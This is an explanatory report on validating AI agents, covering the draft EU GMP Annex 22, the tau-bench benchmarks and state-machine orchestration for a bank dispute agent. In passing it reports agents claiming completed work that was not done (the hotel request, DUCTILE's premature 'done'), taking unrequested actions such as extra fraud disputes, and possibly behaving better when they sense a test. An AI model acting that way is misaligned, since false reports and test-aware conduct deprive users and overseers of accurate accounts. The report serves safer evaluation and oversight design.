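The proposed Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines would keep generative models out of the most important decisions in drug factories. This is stricter than the approach of US and UK bank regulators, who let banks decide how far an agent may act. Manufacturers have to follow the GMP guidelines to sell medicines in the EU, and Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that this applies wherever the factory is. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators outside Europe.

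The European Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025, and it remains a draft in late 2026. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but by June the forecast had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still treated the text as unadopted in its October 19 update. The published scope has not changed since July 2025, although EMA is reconsidering the exclusion of generative models.

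### Static, dynamic and deterministic

PIC/S's *Annex 22* calls a use of AI critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A machine learning model must pass two tests before a factory may use it for a critical purpose.

The model must be static, meaning it does not adapt its performance during use by incorporating new data. This excludes dynamic models, which keep learning automatically. The model must also be deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The drafters conclude that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

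An agent with frozen parameters can still fail to act the same way from one run to the next. Suppose that, given a certain history, its model outputs a request for a maintenance log with probability 0.8 and for a supplier's file with probability 0.2. Two runs from that history will produce the same request only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. After five such choices, the chance that the two runs still match is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

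The draft excludes language models by name, so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by removing the random draw and having the model always pick its most probable next word. Even with that setting, the agent's output could vary, because the factory's records change from day to day and the agent rarely receives exactly the same history twice.

The annex's definitions of a static model do not clearly cover an agent that keeps notes between tasks. The glossary describes a static model as one whose parameters have all been "finally set", while the scope section's criterion is whether the model adapts to new data during use. Such an agent meets the glossary's definition but arguably not the scope section's criterion.

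| System | Static? | Deterministic? | Critical use under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model with frozen parameters | Yes | Yes | Allowed, with controls |
| Vision model that retrains itself every night | No | Only between updates | Excluded |
| Agent whose history the factory wipes after each task | Yes | No | Excluded |
| Agent that keeps notes between tasks | Unclear | No | Excluded |

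Neither test measures accuracy. A deterministic vision model that misses a crack in an image will miss it every time it receives that image. This consistency lets a tester reproduce the error and confirm that a new version has fixed it.

### Controls on a permitted model

A good example of a permitted model is one that inspects containers of injectable drugs. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the industry's international federation, explains that some countries require manufacturers to inspect every filled container visually. Inspection by staff is slow, and conventional image software rejects many good containers. Deep learning can reduce these false rejects.

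Suppose a factory wants a vision model to reject cracked vials. Before any acceptance test, an expert in the process has to approve a description of the model's intended use. The description covers the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and divides them into subgroups, for example by type of defect or production line.

The expert also sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and these must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors catch 95% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 95%. The factory therefore needs to know its inspectors' catch rate, but Drapeau believes most organizations have never measured the error rates of the human processes they automate.

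The test set must be large enough to give statistical confidence for each subgroup. A model that catches 49 of 50 cracked vials scores 98%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 89%, so the model could be worse than the inspectors. If it catches 294 of 300, the score is the same, but the interval extends down only to about 95.7%. With six types of defect, the factory would need 1,800 defective vials for the same precision on each, which is a lot to collect when defects are rare.

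The rules on independent test data are the most detailed in the draft. Nobody may use the test vials to develop or train the model, and if the test data were split from a common pool, developers must never have had access to them. The factory logs who opens the test data and how often it uses them. The count matters because a team that tries twenty versions on the same vials and keeps the best one has partly fitted its model to the test. US bank supervisors asked for independent challenge under SR 11-7 but did not specify in this much detail who could open a file.

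During testing, the system also records which features of an image led to each decision, for instance as a heat map, and a reviewer checks that those features are relevant. If most of the cracked vials in the training set came from one production line with a dark background, the model could score well by recognizing the background instead of the cracks, and the heat map would show this.

Under the annex, the system logs a confidence score for each classification where applicable, and factories should consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. If a factory inspects 100,000 vials a day and the model is undecided on 1% of them, staff have to inspect 1,000 a day by hand. Raising the confidence threshold reduces unreliable decisions but increases manual work.

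Once the model is in use, the factory monitors its performance and checks that incoming images still resemble those it was tested on. Any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects in the images requires a documented decision on whether to retest. For example, a new type of glass in the vials can invalidate the test results even though the model has not changed.

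### An agent investigates the rejects

Suppose the reject rate rises in one week from 0.5% to 2%, or from 500 vials a day to 2,000. A quality manager asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the inspection records, the maintenance log and the purchasing files, and finds two changes from that week. A technician increased the force of the machine that crimps caps onto the vials, and the factory switched to a new glass supplier. The agent attributes the rise to the increased crimping force and proposes reducing it.

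The false rejects occur because the glass of the new vials has a faint molding line, which the vision model misclassifies as a crack. Reducing the force would not prevent them and could loosen the seals that keep the vials sterile.

| Task | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Vision model rejects damaged vials | Critical; allowed with the full set of controls |
| Agent finds and summarizes records for an investigator | Non-critical; allowed under qualified staff |
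| Agent names the cause and proposes a new crimping force | Disputed; depends on whether the impact is "direct" |
| Agent changes the crimping force itself | Critical; excluded |

The vision model was of a permitted type, and following the rules for it would have helped here. The new glass changed the objects in the images, so the factory should have considered a retest before the first new vial reached the production line. A heat map from that retest would have highlighted the molding line.

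The proposal is the hard case because its impact is arguably only indirect, since an engineer decides whether to adopt it, yet it names a specific setting on a machine that affects sterility. Drapeau distinguishes retrieving past deviations for a human investigator from determining their probable root cause, which requires much stronger evidence even with the same model and records. A cautious factory would have the agent list both changes with the supporting records and let the engineer decide the cause.

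For non-critical work, the draft makes trained and qualified staff responsible for ensuring that a generative model's output is suitable. The other controls are optional and should be considered where they apply. IFPMA says generative models can support work such as drafting text for regulatory reports and searching for technical knowledge.

Exclusion is itself a control, and a factory can enforce it by giving the agent no connector to the crimping machine. This works no matter how often the agent is wrong. An inspector can also check the agent's access tokens much faster than they could test its judgment.

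Exclusion stops the agent from acting on the machine directly, but an error in the agent's proposal still reaches the machine if the engineer accepts it without checking. IFPMA warns of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's results without checking them thoroughly, and thinks it may be more common with language models because their output resembles human work. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a manufacturer a warning letter about a related failure. According to Drapeau, the manufacturer had put AI-generated specifications and master production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. Production staff follow these documents, so drafting them can be more critical than it looks.

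The draft partly addresses this problem. If a factory tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual task, and may have to review every output. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can detect specific faults under time pressure, such as a fabricated reference or an unsupported causal claim, and retesting them whenever the system, its version or its use changes. In the vial factory, this could mean giving the engineer past investigations with a wrong cause inserted and counting how many of these errors she catches. Drapeau has a commercial interest in the idea because it advises manufacturers on workforce qualification, but the tests would measure how well human review works, which would otherwise be assumed.

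### Objections to the line

Industry's main complaint is that the annex oversimplifies risk by dividing uses into critical and non-critical. In its consultation response, ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, argued that risk is a spectrum and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It also warned that, because the annex doesn't define "direct impact", companies could treat harmless uses as critical. ISPE wants factories to be able to use learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical work if a rigorous risk assessment justifies it.

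The second complaint is that the draft will age quickly. ISPE asked the inspectors to specify the results they want, not the methods for achieving them, since detailed methods could soon need updating and discourage newer ones. Early mistakes would also be hard to correct, because the EU's annexes are regulation, not guidance, as IFPMA points out, and other countries may adopt the text through PIC/S. For models that learn in use, IFPMA suggests that regulators could agree in advance on the performance an updated version must reach. Both organizations represent companies that would benefit from looser rules, but the inspectors' own reconsideration before finishing the text supports the concern that it will age quickly.

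The argument for the line starts with how factories show that medicines are safe. A sterility test destroys the vial, so a manufacturer can't test every vial it sells. It tests a sample and relies on the process to make the rest the same way. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, that yesterday's evidence applies tomorrow because the system is still sufficiently like the one the factory tested.

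Random variation alone doesn't break this continuity. Drapeau points out that manufacturers already rely on people and on biological tests with variable results. A factory could run an agent many times on the same investigations and measure how often it names the right cause. If variation were the only problem, the exclusion would be hard to defend.

The better argument is that language models have trouble meeting the draft's other controls. Drapeau identifies four difficulties:

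- A manufacturer can't inspect a supplier's training data, so it can't prove that its test cases were absent from them.
- A model's account of its own reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.
- The probability a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true.
- A supplier can change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing.

Two of these problems are easier to solve than Drapeau suggests. The draft allows a factory to collect test data after training, so it could use investigations that happened after the supplier froze the model. These would be independent of the model, though a new version would need new cases. A factory can also run a downloadable model on its own servers, where nobody else can change it. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to avoid. They matter because, in the molding line example, the agent could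 have given a fluent and confident explanation blaming the crimping machine.

These weaknesses justify barring an agent from controlling the crimping force, but they don't justify treating every critical use alike. Suppose another agent can only hold a suspicious batch until a person inspects it. A false alarm delays medicine, but if the agent misses a defect, the factory's existing checks still apply, provided staff don't relax them. The draft would probably exclude this agent just as firmly as one that releases batches for sale.

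### What the inspectors may change

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, described a possible new approach in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). The drafting group would decide whether to replace the test of whether a model's output is deterministic or probabilistic with one based on the model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how well a factory can reduce the risks. The new test would bring the annex closer to the OCC's classification by consequence.

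EMA then held a workshop on safeguards for generative models on June 30 and July 1, 2026. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for the event, included questions about what evidence would show that safeguards are reliable and how they could remain effective when the underlying model changes. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be sufficient. It singled out areas where defects are hard to detect and the impact on patients is high. The crimping force fits that description because a slightly loose seal may pass visual inspection. A test based on impact would therefore probably still keep the agent away from that setting, but would give the factory a chance to argue for the agent that only holds suspicious batches.

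## Testing whole tasks with the tau-bench customer service benchmarks

The customer service field has done the most work on EMA's question about what evidence would show that safeguards are reliable. Tau-bench is a family of public benchmarks in which an agent has to complete a whole task for a simulated customer. Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, released the first version in 2024. The banking version, from March 2026, includes tasks similar to the dispute agent's work.

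### Why an accuracy score is not enough

A bank can validate its default score on held-out data, meaning old loans that the developers did not use to build the model. The nearest equivalent for the dispute agent would be to give it closed case files and compare its decisions with those of the employees who handled them.

Such a test would miss an agent that reaches the right verdict but fails to carry it out. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a support agent that tells a hotel guest it has added her request for a quiet room, although the request field in the booking is still empty. A tester who read only the conversation would pass this run. The test would also miss an agent that read the cardholder's mortgage file before reaching the right verdict. And if the agent asks the shop a question the employee never asked, the closed file won't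 contain a reply.

A proper test needs working copies of the bank's systems and something to simulate the customer and the shop. It has to check the steps the agent took, the final state of the records and whether the agent obeyed the bank's policy.

### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent cannot see.

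In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so the only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle. The agent must also tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The grade is a product:

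r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The conversation can take any course, and no person or model has to judge it. This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

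The grade can miss a broken rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which violates the policy but leaves the database the same as if the agent had asked. When they removed the policy from the agent's instructions, the success rate of gpt-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess. Most of its successes on the shop tasks therefore reflect common sense more than adherence to the policy. A bank can run the same experiment on its own agent. If the agent passes a scenario without the bank's policy, passing that scenario is poor evidence that it follows the policy.

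### One success or eight in a row

In 2024, gpt-4o solved 61% of the 115 shop tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks in a single attempt. It had a less than 25% chance of solving the same shop task in all eight attempts. The researchers traced 36 failed shop runs to the agent. Just over half of these involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. In most of the others, the agent chose the wrong kind of action or completed only part of the request.

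The eight-attempt figure is pass^8. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages this over all tasks.

Suppose the dispute agent handles one scenario correctly in 6 of 8 trials. For one attempt, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75. For four attempts it is

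C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 ≈ 0.21

Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32. This method gives too high a result on average, because 0.75 is an estimate and the fourth power magnifies an overestimate more than an underestimate.

Programmers often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any group of four must include a success. That measure suits a programmer who can test four drafts and keep the best, but not a bank issuing credits, because each attempt could post a credit to an account.

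An average also doesn't show where an agent fails. Suppose agent A succeeds in 6 of 8 trials on each of two scenarios, while agent B succeeds in all 8 on one and 4 of 8 on the other. Both average 0.75 for one attempt. When four attempts must all succeed, A scores 0.21 and B scores (1 + 1/70)/2 ≈ 0.51. B is easier to manage because the bank can send the second kind of dispute to an employee. The 2024 results look more like B's. If gpt-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual score was higher, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

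### From phone support to banking

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools too. Its new tasks involve technical support for a phone company, where the agent can change the account but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. Success rates were 18 to 25 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide the customer than when it controlled every tool itself. The dispute agent similarly depends on the customer when she has to confirm a charge in the bank's app.

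The researchers also generated the tasks with a program. Each fault comes with code that creates it, code that fixes it and code that checks the fix. Combining these faults produced 2,285 tasks, and they chose 114 of them. The program confirmed that each task failed until the whole fix was in place.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking version, in which the agent has to find the policy before it can follow it. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and some tools appear only in those documents. The average task needs about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), ordinary code rather than a model grades all but one of the 97 tasks.

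Two of the tasks concern disputes. In one, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In the other, the agent opens a dispute and learns that it is under review. The customer then claims that all her disputes have been approved and asks for the credits, and many agents posted them without checking.

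When Shi and colleagues gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, the best success rate rose from 25.5% to 39.7%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. The search tool still mattered, as Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18% of tasks with keyword search and 25% when it could explore the files through a command line. A score therefore describes a whole configuration, and a bank can't apply a public leaderboard score to its own agent.

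Sierra's *τ-knowledge* lists GPT-5.5 in first place as of about May 2026, with 37.4% for one attempt and 20.6% for four. In early December, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, listed Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Some of the increase since May may come from differences in how the two organizations ran the test.

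In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores for the older tasks. They reran the English versions with corrected scoring while making a Japanese version. The table gives the best single-attempt score in each set of results. Sierra has revised some tasks since their release, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

| Tasks | Number at release | Best score at release | Best recent score found |
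|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (2024) | 115 | 61%, gpt-4o | 89%, Qwen3.5-397B |
| Airline (2024) | 50 | 35%, gpt-4o | 87%, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 |
| Phone support (2025) | 114 | 49%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5%, Qwen3.5-397B |
| Banking (2026) | 97 | 25.5%, GPT-5.2 | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max |

Sierra's newest benchmark, *Hyper-τ-bench*, tests whether models can build customer service agents. Open Source For You reports that the best automated system passed 23.9% of the test runs, compared with 82.2% for an agent that experts built.

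### Where the benchmarks go wrong

Many failures in these tests come from errors in the tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page at Princeton, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Sierra has since corrected many tasks with help from Amazon and Anthropic (described in its *τ³-Bench* announcement), but Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passes only if it picks the one in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% on the six faulty airline tasks and 78% on the repaired versions, even though those were in Japanese.

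Benchmark scores can also be too high. The original scoring treated an empty reply as a technical fault and, if retries did not help, dropped the run from the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs this way and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty replies as failures, the score was 28.7%. Princeton withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

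The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone support conversations. In banking, Shi and colleagues found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. They add that their simulated customers lack the varied expertise and imperfect grammar of real ones. This probably makes the test too easy. In phone support, agents tended to do worse with a simulated retired librarian who found technology overwhelming than with an office administrator who used a phone daily.

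Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists that benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models. It can still help find faults in how a model is hosted. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model hosts, uses the airline tasks on its *τ²-Bench* page to compare hosts that serve the same model. A capable model should do well on these tasks, so a low score suggests a problem with the host.

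For a bank, the most serious weakness is that the grade ignores how much harm a failure does. An agent that forgets to mention a price gets a zero, and so does one that credits a stranger's account. Newer tests partly separate the two. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), a set of 555 business tasks, the checks can include "protected state", and sixteen systems passed between 64% and 84% of tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks and gives zero for any guardrail violation. GPT-6 Astra earned 68.5% with partial credit, but completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks. This scoring still treats all violations as equally bad.

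An agent may recognize that it is being tested, for example from invented names or unusually tidy records, and behave more carefully than it would in real use. The tau-bench grade cannot reveal this, because a careful run looks the same whether or not the agent recognized the test.

### A release procedure for the dispute agent

A bank would do best to build its own test on the tau-bench pattern. Its scenarios could combine five complaints (such as non-delivery or a wrong amount), four replies from the shop (including none), one or two matching charges, and a credit call that either works or times out, which makes 80 combinations. Suppose the bank removes those that make no sense, adds unusual cases from its own files, and ends up with 100 scenarios. Employees who did not write a scenario should check its expected outcome, as reviewers did for the banking benchmark. The bank should also run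 the test on an agent that does nothing. If this agent passes a scenario in which the right decision is to refuse a claim, the grader must also check the explanation to the customer.

Each scenario then needs a list of what must happen and what must never happen. For the lamp that never arrived, the list could look like this:

| Where the grader looks | Required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final records | One credit of $240 to the card that paid | A second credit, a credit to another account, or a change to an unrelated record |
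| Tool calls | The agent reads the shop's reply before it proposes a credit | A look at the mortgage file, or a credit above $100 without an employee's approval |
| Messages | The customer learns the outcome | The agent reports a credit that is not in the ledger |

The ban on unrelated changes matters because agents sometimes do too much. Sierra describes models that correctly ordered a replacement card and then filed a fraud dispute that the customer had not requested.

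The bank should run every scenario several times. The original benchmark used up to eight attempts per scenario, and the banking version used four. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that uses twenty. With eight attempts per scenario, the bank would have 800 runs, which would cost about $120 at the roughly 15 cents per run that Barres and colleagues paid in 2025. Even at $5 per run, the $4,000 total would be small compared with the cost of a bad release.

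The bank should set its pass marks before the first run. For ordinary errors, it could borrow the rule in the draft Annex 22 and require the agent to do at least as well as the employees it replaces, measured on the same scenarios. A single forbidden outcome should block the release until someone has found and fixed the cause. Even if none occurs in 800 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, assuming forbidden outcomes are independent). At that rate, about 22 of the 6,000 small disputes that no employee reviews each month would end in a forbidden outcome, so the bank still needs the gateway.

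The agent should then work on incoming disputes while the gateway holds every credit and message until an employee approves or rejects it. At this stage the agent deals with real customers and has fewer signs that it is being tested. The employees' decisions also show how often they disfavor the agent's choices, although automation bias may lead them to approve some they would otherwise reject.

The bank should repeat this test whenever it revalidates the agent, including after a change to the search method or the model's host. Small declines take many runs to detect. If the old version succeeds in 85% of runs, the bank needs about 2,400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. It needs fewer if it compares the versions scenario by scenario. The bank should also keep some scenarios hidden from the team that writes the agent's instructions, as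 the draft Annex 22 requires for test data.

The log of each run should record which model produced each output. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the tasks instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log entry. A bank that missed such an entry could approve one model based on another model's answers.

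## Orchestration in an engineering-analysis agent

A designer has to decide whether the language model or the orchestrator chooses the order of the steps. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) left the order to the model and the engineering calculations to conventional programs. They tried this at the engine division of GKN Aerospace in Sweden, where Pradas-Gómez is employed.

### Preparing loads for a jet engine part

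GKN makes the turbine rear structure, a part near the back of a jet engine that transfers forces between neighboring parts. The engine's manufacturer sends GKN a file of 100 load cases, each a set of forces the part has to withstand. Before GKN can simulate the part's strength, an engineer must convert the file for the simulation program, select the cases with the most extreme forces and compare them with the previous delivery. A written company procedure sets out these steps.

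In the trial, the new file differed from the previous one in four ways:

| Change | Effect on an ordinary script |
|---|---|
| YAML file format instead of JSON | The script cannot read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | Wrong forces, with no error message |
| "Left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | The simulation fails later |
| Forces in one direction need multiplying by 1.04 | Wrong forces, with no error message |

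The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It read the procedure from a document server, inspected the data and wrote a script that called ductile-loads, a software package that converts units, selects the extreme cases and writes the simulation files. An engineer supervised the work and approved the result.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues derived twelve requirements for such a system from earlier literature:

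| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Inspectability | Engineers and auditors can read every prompt, plan and tool call |
| Reproducibility | The company pins and logs the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| Deterministic execution boundary | Verified programs do the engineering calculations |
| Traceability | Every file links to the step that produced it |
| Data governance | Data flows comply with confidentiality and export rules |
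| Human oversight | Engineers review plans and sign off on results |
| Robustness to routine variation | The agent copes with new formats, units and names without changes to certified tools |
| Observability | Records of model and tool calls are enough to diagnose a failure |
| Minimal coupling | Tools have simple interfaces, and engineers can run the generated code themselves |
| Repeated evaluation | The company runs each test case several times and reports pass^k |
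| Change control | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or procedure triggers a new evaluation |
| Documentation quality | The procedures are clear enough for an agent to follow |

The deterministic execution boundary matters most for safety, because the company can test a deterministic package once and reuse it. But the boundary does not protect against errors in the 85-line script that the model had just written to do the multiplication by 1.04, the renaming and the format conversion. That script is also deterministic, but nobody had verified it, and the package would accept its mistakes as valid input. The engineer therefore has to read the script as well as the results.

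A bank can restrict the model's role further. Its dispute agent should identify the disputed charge, and ordinary code should then look up the amount and calculate the legal deadline, so that the model never has to write the figure $240.

### Two engineers and ten repeated runs

Two engineers did the task with the agent. One, who was used to working with agents, delegated the whole task. The agent found the four changes and proposed a seven-step plan. After the engineer approved the plan, the agent reduced the 100 load cases to six. It worked for about four and a half minutes, and the engineer spent six minutes checking its script and files.

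The other engineer had never worked with an agent and requested one step at a time, running scripts eight times in a 22-minute session. Near the end, the engineer asked the agent to compare the work with the company's procedure, and the agent found and fixed three departures from it. When asked for a final check, the agent reported that the work covered every processing step, but nobody had applied the factor of 1.04. The engineer then remembered it. The factor was in the task description, but the published summary of the session does not show the agent opening that document. Both engineers ended with the same correct files.

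The researchers then ran the agent ten times on the same task. A program compared the final loads with an output that a company expert had checked, while a language model judged whether each script handled all four changes. All ten runs passed. With k successes in k runs, the lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate is

0.05^(1/k)

which is 74% for ten runs. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues borrow the standards for aerospace materials to show how many consecutive successes stronger claims would need: 29 for a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 for 99%. They still recommend only ten or more runs before deployment, because an engineer remains responsible for every result.

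These runs are weaker evidence of adaptability than they seem from the score. The task description already mentioned the new file format and the factor of 1.04, so the agent had to discover only the units and names itself. The agent also had the script from the previous analysis. The researchers acknowledge that two engineers are too few to generalize from, that another model might perform differently, and that they have not tested other companies or spatial work such as building geometry. The approach also requires written procedures. GKN's procedures lacked steps that experienced engineers knew from practice, so the team had to add them while developing the agent.

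### Fixed workflows, state machines and free loops

DUCTILE's agent ran in a free loop, in which the model can call any available tool at any time until it decides it has finished. The alternatives are a fixed workflow, in which a program sets every step, and a state machine, in which the model chooses among a few permitted next steps.

In a fixed workflow, the model works only inside each step. One deployed agent in *Measuring Agents in Production* always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a prompt can't guarantee that a model follows a set order, whereas program code can. A designer can therefore prove that a check always runs before a write, and can calculate the maximum number of steps in advance. However, the workflow can't respond to anything its designer did not foresee, so a fixed script at GKN would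 have stopped at the YAML file.

An orchestrator built as a state machine records the task's current state, such as "waiting for the shop". Each state has a list of permitted next states, and a transition may also have a guard, a condition that must be true before the orchestrator allows it. The model proposes a transition, and the orchestrator rejects it if the next state is not on the list or the guard is false.

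This makes it possible to prove that a rule holds on every path through the task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method, called model checking, in which a program explores the possible states and looks for a path that breaks a rule. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) gives a medical example with nine states, in which every prescription must lead to a review or an aborted consultation. The designer has to foresee the states but not every route between them.

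The proof covers the order of the steps but not the quality of the work. *StateGate* (2026) points out that an agent can make a legal transition without having completed the step. The medical system has this weakness because it lets a consultation leave the diagnosis state once a confidence score reaches 0.7, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests a state machine on engineering work similar to GKN's. The agent builds simulation models step by step, moving between generating, verifying and refining each step. It passed 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems, with a second AI agent playing the supervising engineer. Both failed runs made only transitions that the state machine allowed. In one, a unit mismatch between steps appeared only when the agent extracted the results, and the agent's repair damaged the model. In the other, the agent reported a stress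 with the wrong sign, and the error passed both layers of checks and the simulated engineer's review.

A free loop allows the most adaptation, as the two GKN engineers' very different sessions show, but the designer can prove little about how it will run. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a typical version, which stops when the model requests no more tools or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. The maximum guarantees that the loop ends, but the designer can prove nothing about the order of tool calls unless the gateway records earlier calls and checks each new one against them.

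### The dispute agent as a state machine

A state machine suits the dispute agent because the bank knows the main stages in advance but not which ones a given case will need. A version for credit cards could look like this:

| State | What happens | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | The model decides whether the message is a dispute | Find charge; Notify; Manual |
| Find charge | The model extracts the shop and amount, and code searches for matches | Ask shop if one charge matches; Ask customer, once, if several do; Manual otherwise |
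| Ask customer | The model asks which charge she means | Find charge on a reply; Manual after seven days |
| Ask shop | The model requests proof of delivery | Wait |
| Wait | The orchestrator runs a timer | Assess on a reply or after 20 days |
| Assess | The model compares the evidence with the claim | Check credit; Notify with a refusal, if the shop has replied; Ask shop, once more; Manual |
| Check credit | Code tests the proposed credit | Post credit; Manual |
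| Post credit | Software posts the credit to the ledger | Notify if the ledger confirms it; Manual otherwise |
| Notify | The model writes to the customer | Closed |
| Manual | An employee takes over | Closed |

In the lamp case, this would prevent the agent from asking the shop about the wrong order. Two charges of $240 match, so the orchestrator requires the model to ask the customer which one it is before contacting the shop.

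The agent can move money only through the transition from Check credit to Post credit. Its guard has four conditions:

- The amount equals the disputed charge in the ledger.
- The credit goes to the account that paid.
- The bank has posted no other credit in this case.
- The amount is at most $100, or an employee has approved it.

A reviewer can prove that the agent cannot bypass this guard by deleting that one transition and tracing every remaining path, none of which reaches Post credit. No path leads from Post credit back to an earlier stage, so the agent cannot start a second credit in the same case, though whether software can safely repeat a call that timed out depends on the ledger's interface. The proof does not show that the customer deserves the money, because the model could still misread the shop's receipt.

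The reviewer also has to look for dead ends. Suppose Find charge had transitions only for one match and for several. A customer who mistyped the amount would produce no match, and her case would stay there until it missed its legal deadline. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. A model writes a plan for each task as a state machine. Before any tool call, a verification program checks that the plan cannot get stuck, that each call meets its tool's conditions and that every path obeys the business's rules. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

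### Saved state, limits and fallback

The shop may take days to reply, so the orchestrator has to save the case and resume it later. The simplest method is to save the conversation. Roman and Roman's software writes it to a file that another supplier's model can continue from. Lei and colleagues instead discard the conversation when the agent enters a new working state, and rebuild a short context from saved files. The rebuilt context was about 11,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and never grew beyond 55,000, even in a run of 1,144 model calls. Rebuilding keeps old clutter out of the context, but a false fact in the saved files would return with every rebuild.

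For each dispute, the saved record should include the current state, the evidence, the number of attempts, the deadline and the version of every part. Version pinning is easy to undo by accident. DUCTILE's requirements include pinned versions, but the agent's standing instructions in the trial were to use the latest version of any tool unless the engineer specified otherwise. If the bank changes the agent while a dispute is waiting, it should either finish the case with the old version or repeat the assessment with the new one.

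The state machine also makes a cost limit easy to set. A dispute that uses both permitted repeats makes nine passes through states where the model works. If the orchestrator allows five model calls per pass, the case can use at most 45 calls, which cost $2.25 at five cents each. When the agent reaches a limit, the case should go to an employee with its evidence attached. Similarly, after a fixed number of failed attempts, Lei and colleagues' agent asks the engineer whether to continue, stop or discuss the problem.

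The model should not decide on its own when a task is finished. DUCTILE's agent did, and in the second engineer's session it reported success too early. The orchestrator should close a dispute only when the bank's records show that the customer has received a reply and any credit due. An employee should also be able to stop the agent at any point without losing the saved case.

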